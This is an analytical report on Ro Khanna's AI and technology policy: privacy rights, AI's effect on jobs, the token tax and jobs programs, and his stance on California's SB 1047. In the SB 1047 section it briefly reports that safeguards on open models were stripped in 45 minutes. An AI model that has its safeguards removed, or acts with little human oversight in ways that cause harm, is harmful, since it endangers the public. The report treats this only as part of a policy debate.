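# Ro Khanna on AI regulation, jobs and Silicon Valley

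## Who Ro Khanna is, and his ideas on technology before the AI boom

Ro Khanna (born 1976) is a Democrat who has represented California's 17th district, in Silicon Valley, in the US House of Representatives since January 2017. His proposals on artificial intelligence include a tax on businesses that replace workers with AI and a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Many of these ideas go back to a list of online rights that he drafted for his party's leaders in 2018 and to his 2022 book about spreading technology jobs beyond the coasts.

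Khanna studied economics at the University of Chicago and law at Yale. From 2009 to 2011 he was a deputy assistant secretary in President Obama's Commerce Department. The Brookings Institution used that title to introduce him on its podcast in *Rep. Ro Khanna on democratizing our digital transformation*, but in *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) calls himself a former "deputy secretary", a much more senior job that ranks second in the department.

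After Commerce he joined a Silicon Valley law firm, and in 2014 he challenged Mike Honda, the district's seven-term Democratic congressman. Khanna lost by 48 percent to 52. He ran again in 2016 and won by 61 to 39. Technology executives backed him both times, including Marissa Mayer of Yahoo, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google. Voters have re-elected him five times since, most recently in November 2026.

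The district takes in Cupertino, Sunnyvale, Santa Clara and parts of San Jose and Fremont. Apple, Intel and Yahoo have their headquarters there, and the median household income is about $187,000. It is a safe Democratic seat. Khanna is on the left of his party (he co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign) but calls himself a "progressive capitalist". He has served on the House Armed Services and Oversight committees, and since January 2026 he has been the top Democrat on the select committee on China.

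### The Internet Bill of Rights

In the spring of 2018, Facebook faced criticism because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of users without their consent. Khanna was already calling for an "Internet Bill of Rights" that April, in an NPR interview carried by the Ohio station WOSU (2018). He named three rights: to know what data companies hold on you, to move it and to delete it. He expected Republicans and libertarians to support the idea because they too believe in a right to privacy.

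The same month, Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats, asked Khanna to write the list. According to Swisher's New York Times column *Introducing the Internet Bill of Rights* (2018), he consulted the Center for Democracy and Technology, Apple, Google, Facebook, the former Obama official Nicole Wong, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. The Washington Times (2018) reported that he also worked from a 2015 Obama administration version and heard from Amazon, Intel and Microsoft. His advisers therefore included companies that the rules would bind. Axios reported in *Nancy Pelosi's Internet Bill of Rights* (2018) that Pelosi planned sweeping regulation if Democrats won the House, and she floated a new agency to deal with technology.

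Ro Khanna's office, in *Silicon Valley congressman unveils an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018), posted the ten principles in full. Khanna explained them a week later in a TIME op-ed, *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time for an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018). With his glosses, they give each person a right:

1. To know what personal data companies collect and how they use it, in plain language.
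2. To opt in. A company needs a yes before it collects personal data or shares it with anyone else, though Khanna did not want prompts so relentless that people stop reading them.
3. To obtain, correct or delete data "where context is appropriate". Khanna meant something narrower than Europe's "right to be forgotten", which he thought the First Amendment ruled out.
4. To have data kept secure, and to hear promptly about a breach. His example was the credit bureau Equifax, which learned of its 2017 breach on July 29 and told the public on September 7.
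5. To move data from one network to another, including one's list of contacts.
6. To net neutrality, meaning that an internet provider may not block or slow down particular sites, or charge for priority.
7. To internet service without needless data collection. A provider needs a customer's name and address. It does not need the browsing history.
8. To a choice of affordable providers. Khanna cited federal figures that 30 percent of Americans had only one broadband option and 13 percent had none.
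9. Not to suffer unfair discrimination or exploitation based on personal data.
10. To reasonable business practices from anyone who collects personal data, with legal responsibility for those who fall short.

Most of this is privacy and telecoms law. Only the ninth principle bears directly on automated decisions. Khanna did not want, for example, advertisements for high-paying jobs to go disproportionately to men, or searches for black names to bring up more advertisements for arrest records. Software makes those choices, usually without anyone intending the result. The first two principles are also relevant, because a person who knows how a company uses her data, and can refuse, has some control over what goes into the software. But the list does not include a right to an explanation of an automated decision or to a human review of it. Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May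 2018, already restricted important decisions made solely by machine.

Khanna wanted American rules to leave room for innovation, and he did not want to copy Europe's. He told TechTarget that Europe had produced no great technology companies because its rules were "overbroad and overprescriptive". This was his standard position for years, though he later called for much heavier regulation.

The business site Quartz headlined its report *Silicon Valley's congressman introduced a bold—if still unimaginable—internet bill of rights*. Khanna wanted the House to pass landmark legislation by July 2019, but the Energy and Commerce Committee was responsible for the work, and he had no seat on it. He told the trade publication FCW, in *Khanna looks to spruce up online government services* (2018), that he expected the committee's members to write many smaller bills instead of one large one. Democrats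 won the House that November. In December, as Google's chief executive testified, Khanna issued a statement, *Rep. Khanna on next steps for Congress* (2018), urging Congress to use his principles as its guide. The deadline passed without a law. In Competition Policy International's *CPI Talks* (2020), he was still complaining that Congress had done nothing after the big data breaches. He blamed this partly on ignorance, such as that of a member who had questioned Google's chief executive about the iPhone, which Apple makes.

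Later attempts by other members have gone no better. In 2024 the bipartisan *American Privacy Rights Act* lost its section on civil rights, the part closest to Khanna's rule against discrimination by data, after House Republicans objected. Many privacy groups then withdrew their support, and the committee cancelled its session on the bill, which expired in January 2025. House Republicans introduced a new bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, describe it as the current Congress's first major attempt at privacy legislation, which has otherwise been left to the states. The bill would override, or preempt, many state privacy laws, and Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, thinks it widens the split between the parties. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on June 3, as Citizens Against Government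 Waste noted in *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*. Khanna was betting in 2018 that privacy would be easy to agree on, and everyone does seem to favor it in general, but the bills keep failing over the details.

### *Dignity in a Digital Age*

The list became a chapter of Khanna's book *Dignity in a Digital Age*, which Simon & Schuster published in February 2022 and reissued a year later in paperback as *Progressive Capitalism*. The first half of the book is about jobs and the second about citizenship.

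Khanna considers a person to have dignity if she can contribute to the economy and have a say in how it runs, which takes more than respect or a decent income. People want, he writes, to be "agents of their own lives and productive members of society". He takes this idea from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who hold that a society should develop each person's ability to lead the life she chooses. Khanna says any arrangement is flawed if technology billionaires ease their consciences by sending monthly payments to the rest of the country.

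Khanna's argument about jobs starts from the claim that digital work and the wealth it creates are concentrated in very few places. He cites Brookings Institution research finding that five cities account for 90 percent of recent growth in innovation jobs, and that ten metropolitan areas hold nearly half of digital service jobs. Towns of under 50,000 people have had flat job and wage growth since the Great Recession. Meanwhile, the market value of Silicon Valley's companies had passed $10 trillion.

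Khanna also makes a moral argument that nobody should have to leave home to find a decent job. Many economists would answer that people have always moved to where the work is, and that this makes the country richer. Khanna thinks they overlook people's ties to a place, such as having an aging parent nearby or grandchildren at the weekend meal. He also thinks this neglect is partly responsible for the bitterness of American politics, though he adds that jobs will not cure racism.

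The last step in Khanna's argument is that government can spread the jobs. The argument depends most on this step, because someone could accept the earlier ones and still doubt that Washington can move an industry. Khanna's main evidence is the pandemic, which proved that millions of people could do their jobs from anywhere with fast internet. He also cites a Harris poll in which nearly 40 percent of respondents were considering leaving the city, though that doesn't show how many would actually move. And he tells the story of Alex Hughes of eastern Kentucky, who lost his printer-installation business when coal declined. A company called Interapt paid Hughes $400 a week to train in software for six months. He started as a basic coder on $42,000 a year and rose to lead developer on $77,000, working on smart appliances for a firm in Louisville.

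Khanna's proposals follow from this:

- "Digital grant colleges", modeled on the land-grant universities that Congress created in 1862, would teach digital skills suited to their regions.
- A National Digital Corps, modeled on the Peace Corps, would send technology workers to mentor people in struggling towns.
- About ten new technology hubs would get federal money, and employers would get federal incentives to hire software workers in rural areas.
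- Schools could draw on a $5 billion fund to buy laptops for the 11 million students without one.

Khanna proposed that warehouse workers and drivers get higher wages, bargaining rights and a say in how their employers automate. He did not want to lecture them about learning digital skills.

Ryan Grim, who interviewed Khanna for The Intercept (2022), liked the colleges but doubted the training programs. Grim said some of them succeed at huge cost, and many people finish a course and find no job. Contractors can also bill the government for trainees who learn nothing. Khanna conceded most of this. He wanted universities involved, government certification, and courses of under two years designed with the local employers who would be hiring. That is sensible, but it makes the plan depend on employers arriving first, and these towns' original problem was a lack of employers.

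AI is a small part of all this, and no chapter in Khanna's own outline of the book is about it. He wanted to raise federal spending on AI to $25 billion a year, and he treated AI mostly as one more technology in which America should lead. He thought workers should help shape automation, but he did not present it as a threat to the digital jobs he was promising.

The reviews split less by party than one might expect. Nussbaum, reviewing the book for The Nation in *A Manifesto for Dignity in a Digital Age*, admired Khanna's willingness to work with Republicans and his caution about government control of speech. She also disclosed that she has known him since his student days, donates to his campaigns and commented on drafts, which is reason to discount her praise somewhat. Napsha (2022), in *Dignity in a Digital Age by Ro Khanna*, singled out the attempt to treat dignity, like privacy and safety,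 as a value by which to judge technology. Publishers Weekly, in *Dignity in a Digital Age*, called the plan well reasoned. Kirkus Reviews, in *Dignity in a Digital Age* (2021), had few objections to the proposals but complained that dozens of sentences beginning "we must" or "we should" made the book read like a stump speech.

The most useful criticism came from Rob Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank friendly to the industry. In *Dignity in a Digital Age*, a review for the New York Journal of Books, Atkinson (2022) liked the first half of Khanna's book. He agreed that economists dismiss attachment to place too easily, and liked the technology hubs, an idea that came from his own foundation. He disliked the rules for large companies. Khanna had written that collecting data to target advertisements threatens our dignity, and Atkinson replied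 that in that case so do beer commercials during football games. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a beer commercial does not require anyone to record what the viewer reads, but it does show that Khanna uses "dignity" too broadly, for wages, hometowns, privacy and advertising, for the word to settle many disputes.

Atkinson also thought Khanna was too apologetic about automation. Khanna had defended a higher minimum wage against the charge that it would push employers to automate. Atkinson thought progressives should celebrate automation. He argued that poor countries have so little of it because their workers earn too little to make machines worth buying, and that good jobs in America require both a higher minimum wage and more technology in low-wage work.

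Khanna wrote that digital jobs would grow to 25 million by 2025, with a median salary above $80,000. The total is hard to check because he defined digital jobs so broadly. In The Intercept's interview, he insisted that they didn't have to involve coding and could be in manufacturing or retail. Under that definition, the forecast could come true without helping anyone in Kentucky.

Entry-level software work is a sharper test, since that was how Hughes moved up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of more experienced developers did not fall. AI is probably not the only cause, since technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest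 rates had risen. But in 2022 Khanna worried about where the digital jobs would be and assumed there would be more of them, which has not been true for beginners in software. He seems to have noticed this by 2026, when he cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years. Khanna called for 1,000 new trade schools and technical institutes to prepare people for careers that AI can't replace.

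### "AI for the People"

That call comes from "AI for the People", the essay Khanna published in The Nation on April 8, 2026. He rejects two labels in it, "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible) and "doomer" (someone who expects it to end in catastrophe), and calls himself an "AI democratist". He means that the public, through its elected government, should decide how AI is used and who gains from it. The goal is recognizably that of the 2022 book, but the tone is angrier and the remedies go further. The man who found Europe's internet rules overprescriptive now wants to regulate AI like nuclear energy. His program has seven principles:

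1. Keep humans in the loop, so that a person stays in charge of work such as driving a truck even where AI could do it alone.
2. Make every large company bargain with its workers, so that they share in the gains from AI.
3. Stop taxing the hiring of people more heavily than the purchase of machines, and pay every American an annual "data dividend".
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration to put people to work in public service, with money from a wealth tax and a "token tax" on the AI use of businesses that displace labor.
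5. Make data centers pay their full electricity bills and benefit the communities around them.
6. Stop algorithms from spreading hate for the sake of engagement, and eliminate Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.
7. Require outside checks on advanced AI models, under a strong federal agency.

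## AI, jobs and workers' share of the gains

The first four of Khanna's seven principles are about work, and they share one argument. AI can do much of what companies now pay people to do, and owners left to themselves will use it to cut their payrolls. The tax code encourages this because companies owe payroll tax on employees but not on software. So Congress has to change the incentives, and workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains from AI.

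Khanna doesn't object to all automation. According to TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025), a summary of his interview with a technology talk show, he follows Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Acemoglu argues that technology that helps workers does more for the economy than technology that replaces them. Khanna's case depends on a claim like this, because if replacing people were the quickest way for a country to get rich, a government could let it happen and compensate those who lose out.

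The claim about what AI can do is the easiest to accept. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. Khanna still sees limits. He told the economist Paul Krugman in June 2026 that nobody can simply automate goal setting, team building or coming up with new ideas for a particular setting (*Catching Up With Ro Khanna*, 2026). At that rate of doubling, I would not count on those skills staying beyond AI's reach for a whole career.

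It is less clear what owners will do. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed employers how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. Employers may not do what they tell researchers, so payroll records are better evidence.

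### The 16 percent figure

On February 20, 2026, the day he and Bernie Sanders held a town hall at Stanford, Khanna cited a Stanford study on television, saying that young people in AI-exposed jobs have "16% less of a chance of getting these jobs" (transcribed in Grabien's *Rep. Khanna Calls for AI ‘Federal Jobs Program’*). The figure matches the one in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the payroll study that also found the drop in jobs for young software developers.

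The data came from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The sample covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including some 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25, at companies with records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed. They adjusted for company-wide changes so that a bad year at one employer would not look like an effect of AI. For the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed jobs fell 16 percent relative to the least exposed. In absolute terms, their employment in the most exposed jobs fell 6 percent, while that of older workers rose 6 to 9 percent.

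Khanna misstated the finding. The 16 percent figure is a comparison between the numbers of young people in two kinds of job, not an applicant's chance of getting one, which also depends on how many people apply. He also said that AI was one of the reasons young people were struggling, which the study did not establish. He was more careful with Krugman, calling AI "one of the variables" and acknowledging that technology companies blame their own overhiring during the pandemic.

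The August 2026 revision of the 2025 paper gives Khanna's claim about hiring more support than the original did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The gap had also grown. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. But there was no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample had risen about 6 percent since late 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by 4 percent.

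The revision also weakened support for the original 16 percent figure. Estimates of that kind, which adjust for how each company was doing, turned out to depend more on the details of the method, and the researchers now lead with the simpler comparison. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations also shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs. Something other than AI could be hurting graduates, or AI could be hurting them because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.

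Frank and colleagues make the strongest case against blaming AI. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. Once they accounted for interest rates, which were rising at the time, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. Young people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so they also examined over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before the launch.

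But the LinkedIn job records end in December 2024 and the unemployment records in October 2025. The Stanford gap kept widening into mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help them work. Other research is also divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that found declines among young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring. I think AI probably explains some of the gap, and more of its recent growth than of its beginning, but nobody has shown how much.

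### What the tax code does

Khanna's complaint about taxes holds up regardless of who is right about ChatGPT. In "AI for the People", he cites Acemoglu's estimate that companies typically pay 5 percent or less in tax on digital tools but as much as 30 percent when they hire people.

Suppose a company can get a job done by spending $100,000 on either software or a worker. With tax at those rates, the software costs $105,000 and the worker costs $130,000. The software would still be cheaper if its price before tax rose to $123,000. The company would then be replacing a worker with more expensive software purely because of tax, which is wasteful even if you don't care who does the work.

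The figures are rough, though. In a Fox News op-ed that February, Khanna (2026) put the tax on digital tools at "about zero", which would widen the gap to $30,000. He also wrote there that the 30 percent falls on employers and employees together. The employer's own payroll tax is 7.65 percent, or $7,650 on a $100,000 salary, so a company that switches to software doesn't directly save the whole difference. Khanna's payroll tax complaint is still stronger than his objection that robots get accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct their cost from its taxable profit early. Companies already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so early deductions for machines mostly put the two on the same footing.

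Congress could fix the imbalance by taxing work less or taxing machines more. Khanna emphasizes taxing AI, partly because he wants to spend the revenue.

Most of his remedies appear to exist only in essays, interviews and speeches, though he did draft a bill for subsidized jobs in 2018. A House bill to tax AI tokens comes from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, rather than from Khanna. Congress has at least started on the subject. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, the research organization GovAI counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that were explicitly intended to assess or address AI's effects on work.

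### Truck drivers and the human in the loop

Khanna wants a human in the loop for decisions about people's health care and finances, and for medical and legal judgment. In those cases the person is there to catch the machine's mistakes. Requiring a driver in self-driving trucks is harder for him to justify. He concedes that these trucks improve safety and efficiency, so the driver would be there mainly to preserve the job.

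Khanna's position on this has hardened. In the December 2025 interview, according to TBPN Digest's summary, he supported a temporary requirement, lasting roughly five years, that a driver be present while drivers gradually moved into supervision, logistics and handling unusual situations. By April 2026, he was writing that human drivers "must remain in charge, just as pilots must still fly our planes", and he gave no end date. The comparison with pilots gives his argument little support, since the usual reason for having a pilot is safety.

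He also seems to have overstated how unusual the case is. According to the December summary, he compared commercial drivers, at roughly 10 percent of the workforce, with phone operators, who were about 2 percent when machines took over their work. But the 3.6 million truck drivers in his essay are only about 2 percent of a workforce of some 170 million, about the same share as the operators. He may have been counting everyone who drives for a living.

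In 2023 California's legislature passed a rule like Khanna's, which would have required a human on board any self-driving truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Unions said the bill would save hundreds of thousands of jobs, Fortune (2023) reported. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry lobby, argued that automated vehicles don't drive drunk, text or get drowsy, and that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. That figure doesn't show how many crashes automation would prevent, because it leaves out the new mistakes that software would make. But Khanna grants the safety gains, so his rule has to make sense even if the industry is right about safety.

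Keeping a driver in the cab would not cancel those gains, since the software could still do the driving. But the company would still be paying the driver, and the truck might have to stop for the driver to sleep, so the company would have less reason to buy the software. Safer trucks would arrive later, and some people would die in crashes in the meantime. Khanna hasn't said how he weighs those deaths against the jobs.

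I think the five-year version is much easier to defend. It gives drivers time to retire or retrain, and it limits the loss of safety to those five years. A permanent rule would eventually mean hiring young people for a job that exists because the law requires someone to sit there. That fits badly with Khanna's idea of dignity, which depends on contributing something.

### Bargaining over AI

Khanna wants workers at large companies to bargain through unions or elected representatives. An insurer that wanted AI to process its claims, for example, would have to negotiate over what happened to its claims staff, who might get new roles, higher pay, a share of the profits or a shorter week. In his National Press Club speech, *Beyond The Epstein Class*, Khanna (2026) proposed paying workers part of the profits in stock or defined benefits. He had gone further in a 2024 New York Times piece that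 Common Dreams quoted, arguing that workers should help decide "how and when to adopt technologies". He has not said how large a company must be for this to apply or what happens if the talks fail.

Bargaining would help people who already have jobs. If the Stanford researchers are right that companies are adjusting by not hiring, the people losing most are job seekers, whom nobody represents in the bargaining. Bargaining could even hurt them a little, if companies became more reluctant to hire people whose jobs they would later have to negotiate over.

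### The token tax

AI companies charge business customers by the number of tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) that their models process. Khanna told Krugman that a tax on AI use would be easy to add because companies already track usage this way. He expects the tax to discourage automation and raise money, but those aims conflict because a business that automates less also pays less tax.

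Khanna has described two different taxes. In the essay, he would tax AI "used by businesses that displace labor". It would be hard to decide which businesses those are, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Critics already accuse companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts that have ordinary financial causes. This tax would instead give companies a reason not to mention AI. Khanna described a plain tax on tokens to Krugman. That tax would avoid the need to identify which businesses displace labor, but it would also fall on the uses of AI that help workers, which Khanna wants more of.

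Casar's bill avoids some of this difficulty. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that AI companies would pay the tax. Casar explained in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that it would apply to tokens or to revenue from AI sales, whichever raised more, so companies could not avoid it by redefining a token. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses. Nobody would have to investigate each employer, but the government would still have to decide how much unemployment AI had caused, and economists with millions of payroll records disagree about that.

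Many economists object to any tax on AI tokens because businesses use tokens to produce other things. Such a tax changes how a company works, while a tax on profits lets the company choose the most productive method and then takes a share of the profit. In reply, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a surcharge at the point of sale would be enforceable and would collect money where people use AI. I suspect the surcharge would miss companies that run free models on their own computers.

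Khanna insists that he does not want to slow innovation, but a tax meant to discourage automation must slow adoption. The gains he hopes for, such as cheaper housing and medical care, depend on businesses using AI. When Krugman raised the common worry that the United States would lose its lead to China, Khanna answered that Chinese courts were starting to stop companies from laying people off because of AI, and that America should compete by making safer products. The argument about safer products is a good defense of safety rules, but taxing a token does not make a model safer. Khanna still supported a tax in early December 2026, when he told an unofficial congressional hearing that Congress must tax AI as well as regulate it, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

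### The data dividend

The data dividend is the vaguest of the proposals. It would pay people each year for the data they generate for businesses and for government work such as managing traffic. Khanna's essay does not give an amount, a formula or a source of funding. Even $100 each for about 340 million people would cost $34 billion a year.

The data dividend is also hard to reconcile with the objection in his 2022 book to sending people monthly payments. He repeated that objection to Krugman in 2026, when he mocked a plan by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Khanna calculated would give each American about $1,000. Khanna could answer that a dividend pays people for something they supplied. But then the payment should depend on the data's value, and one person's contribution to a model trained on much of the internet is probably worth very little.

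### A jobs program for the young

Khanna clearly prefers paying people to work. In September 2025 he called for a "future workforce administration" that would hire young people for a few years "so their skills don't atrophy", as quoted in Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI*. By April 2026 he was calling the program Work for America. It is modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in the Depression and which employed more than 8 million people. Young people leaving high school or college would care for children and the elderly, rebuild towns or make government agencies easier to use. His more modest 2018 bill would have subsidized public, private and nonprofit employers to take on temporary workers for up to 18 months, with a possible extra year, The Intercept (2018) reported.

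Khanna puts the cost at about $50 billion a year, which a token tax would cover. At a rate of 25 percent, the gap in Acemoglu's figures, raising that much would require $200 billion of taxable AI use a year, and more if the tax discouraged companies from using AI. If each place cost $50,000 in pay and overheads, the money would fund a million places. Khanna has promised every young person the chance, for a few years, and nearly 4 million Americans finish high school each year. The budget is much too small unless most of them turn it down.

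Graduates cheered at Suffolk University's commencement in Boston in May 2026 when Khanna told them that AI must serve "workers, not billionaires". Students elsewhere had booed speakers who praised AI, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Khanna said afterwards that his call to tax AI and fund jobs got some of the loudest applause, and that he had nearly cut it for being too political.

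Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, pointed out a gap in the plan, since many of those graduates had already studied for careers that AI threatens. Khanna replied that college should cost less and that national health insurance would create jobs in health care. He also predicted a boom in legal work on AI. Cheaper college would come too late for people who have just graduated, and his prediction about legal work is a guess. Angelo noted that youth unemployment had fallen to 7.6 percent from a peak of 9.2 percent the year before.

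That is a long way from the 1930s, as Khanna admits, and it helps his free-market critics. Bolt (2026), in *Ro Khanna Says the Threat of AI Demands ‘America’s Next New Deal’* on the conservative site Townhall, contrasted his plan with free markets and economic freedom. Free-market critics usually argue that businesses are better than governments at finding useful work for people, and that a federal program would draw workers away from businesses. Khanna concedes that critics of Roosevelt's program called some of its jobs "boondoggles", but he believes it created meaningful work. He also thinks the public is readier for intervention now that students at Brown and Yale are worried too. That is a reason such a program might pass, but whether the jobs would be worth doing depends on who designs them, and he has given few details about that.

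The 1,000 new trade schools and technical institutes are for people who need a different skill. The trade schools would train electricians, heating and cooling technicians, cosmetologists and drone operators. The institutes would be at public colleges, including historically Black and Hispanic-serving ones, and would copy TechWise, a program Khanna helped launch with Google, Nvidia and Zoom. TechWise students get a $5,000 scholarship and study ten hours a week for nine months. Khanna says they go on to technology jobs paying $75,000 to $100,000.

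The trade schools are a reasonable bet, at least until robots improve. The institutes would prepare people for the kind of entry-level job that has become harder to get, but there is some evidence in their favor. Frank and colleagues also analyzed millions of university syllabi and found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do found their first jobs faster. Those who went into highly exposed occupations also started on higher pay.

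## Safety rules for AI: from opposing SB 1047 to proposing federal licences

Of Khanna's ideas, the federal agency in his seventh principle departs most from his earlier position. In August 2024, he opposed a California bill that would have imposed much weaker checks on advanced AI.

### SB 1047 and the veto letter

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on computing to adapt such a model could also be subject to its developer's duties.

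The bill addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would have committed a serious crime.

Under SB 1047, developers had to protect a model from theft before training it, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous capabilities. The protocol also had to address the risk that the model could help create another powerful model in a dangerous way, which is close to what Khanna now wants to ban. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety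 incidents to the state within 72 hours, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Fines for the most serious violations could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or 30 percent for repeat violations.

Wiener deliberately wrote SB 1047 so that nobody would need the state's permission to train or release an AI model. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) called licensing "overly invasive" and pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended it.

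In a statement on August 13, 2024, reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna agreed that AI needed legislation but said he thought SB 1047 would be ineffective, punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and hurt California's "spirit of innovation". He wanted to start with clear labels on AI-generated products, then add stronger privacy rules to make it harder to target people with misinformation, and antitrust rules so that people don't depend on one or two platforms for information. These may all be good ideas, but they address a different problem from SB 1047, since a label would not stop anyone from using a model to design a pathogen.

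The complaint about small businesses was mostly wrong about whom the bill regulated. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) called it potentially the most widespread false claim about the bill, since few small businesses spend $100 million on training a model. A stronger complaint is that small companies often build on models that large ones give away, and would suffer if the large ones became afraid to release them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, made roughly this argument in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). He feared that a developer who had done all the proper tests could be liable for what somebody else did with a modified copy.

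On August 15 Khanna and seven other California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Their first argument was that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that it required only "reasonable care", and that leading labs had already promised the White House to test for such risks (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). The members were right that the tests were immature, and Wiener conceded that the most relevant federal guidance was still a draft. But immature tests are a reason for a flexible standard, which the bill had. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its precautions with those of its competitors.

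The members also argued that the bill focused too much on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation and deepfakes. This was their weakest argument, because Wiener had already explained that California's legislature addresses such problems in separate bills and that about 30 other AI bills were still pending. Newsom later signed 17 of them, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call.

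The members made a better argument about open models, which anyone can download and change. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do with them. Supporters correctly answered that the shutdown rule applied only to models still under the developer's control. But Brookings acknowledged that a jury might consider it careless to release a dangerous model openly, given that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. So the bill probably would have discouraged some open releases. Whether that counts against the bill depends on whether anyone should be able to download a model that could help kill thousands of people.

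Finally, the members warned that the bill could damage California's economy. Gandhi replied that a company couldn't avoid the bill by moving its headquarters, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state.

On the day of the letter, an Assembly committee approved amendments to the bill, many of them suggested by Anthropic. The amendments removed the threat of perjury charges against developers and restricted the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later that the bill was better but still bad, and that states should defer to Congress on this subject. Khanna did not sign the second letter.

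Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection, which differed from Khanna's, was that it regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, then wrote to the members of Congress who had wanted the veto. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that ARI reminded them they had cited work in Congress as an alternative and urged them to pass the parts of the bill they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections. Congress did not pass those parts.

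### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, with almost no federal rules to replace those laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected in a letter to House leaders and the state's congressional delegation, which includes Khanna (California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025)). Khanna voted against the budget bill, but so did every other House Democrat who voted, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

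President Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws that December. The order could not repeal those laws, so it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, had already argued in a November 26 letter that tying broadband funds to AI policy would punish communities for wanting reasonable safeguards.

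By then, Khanna sided with the states. He told an Axios event in September 2025 that the problem with AI was that "we have no regulation", not that there was too much. In his December interview with the technology talk show, he opposed federal preemption of state AI rules, according to TBPN Digest.

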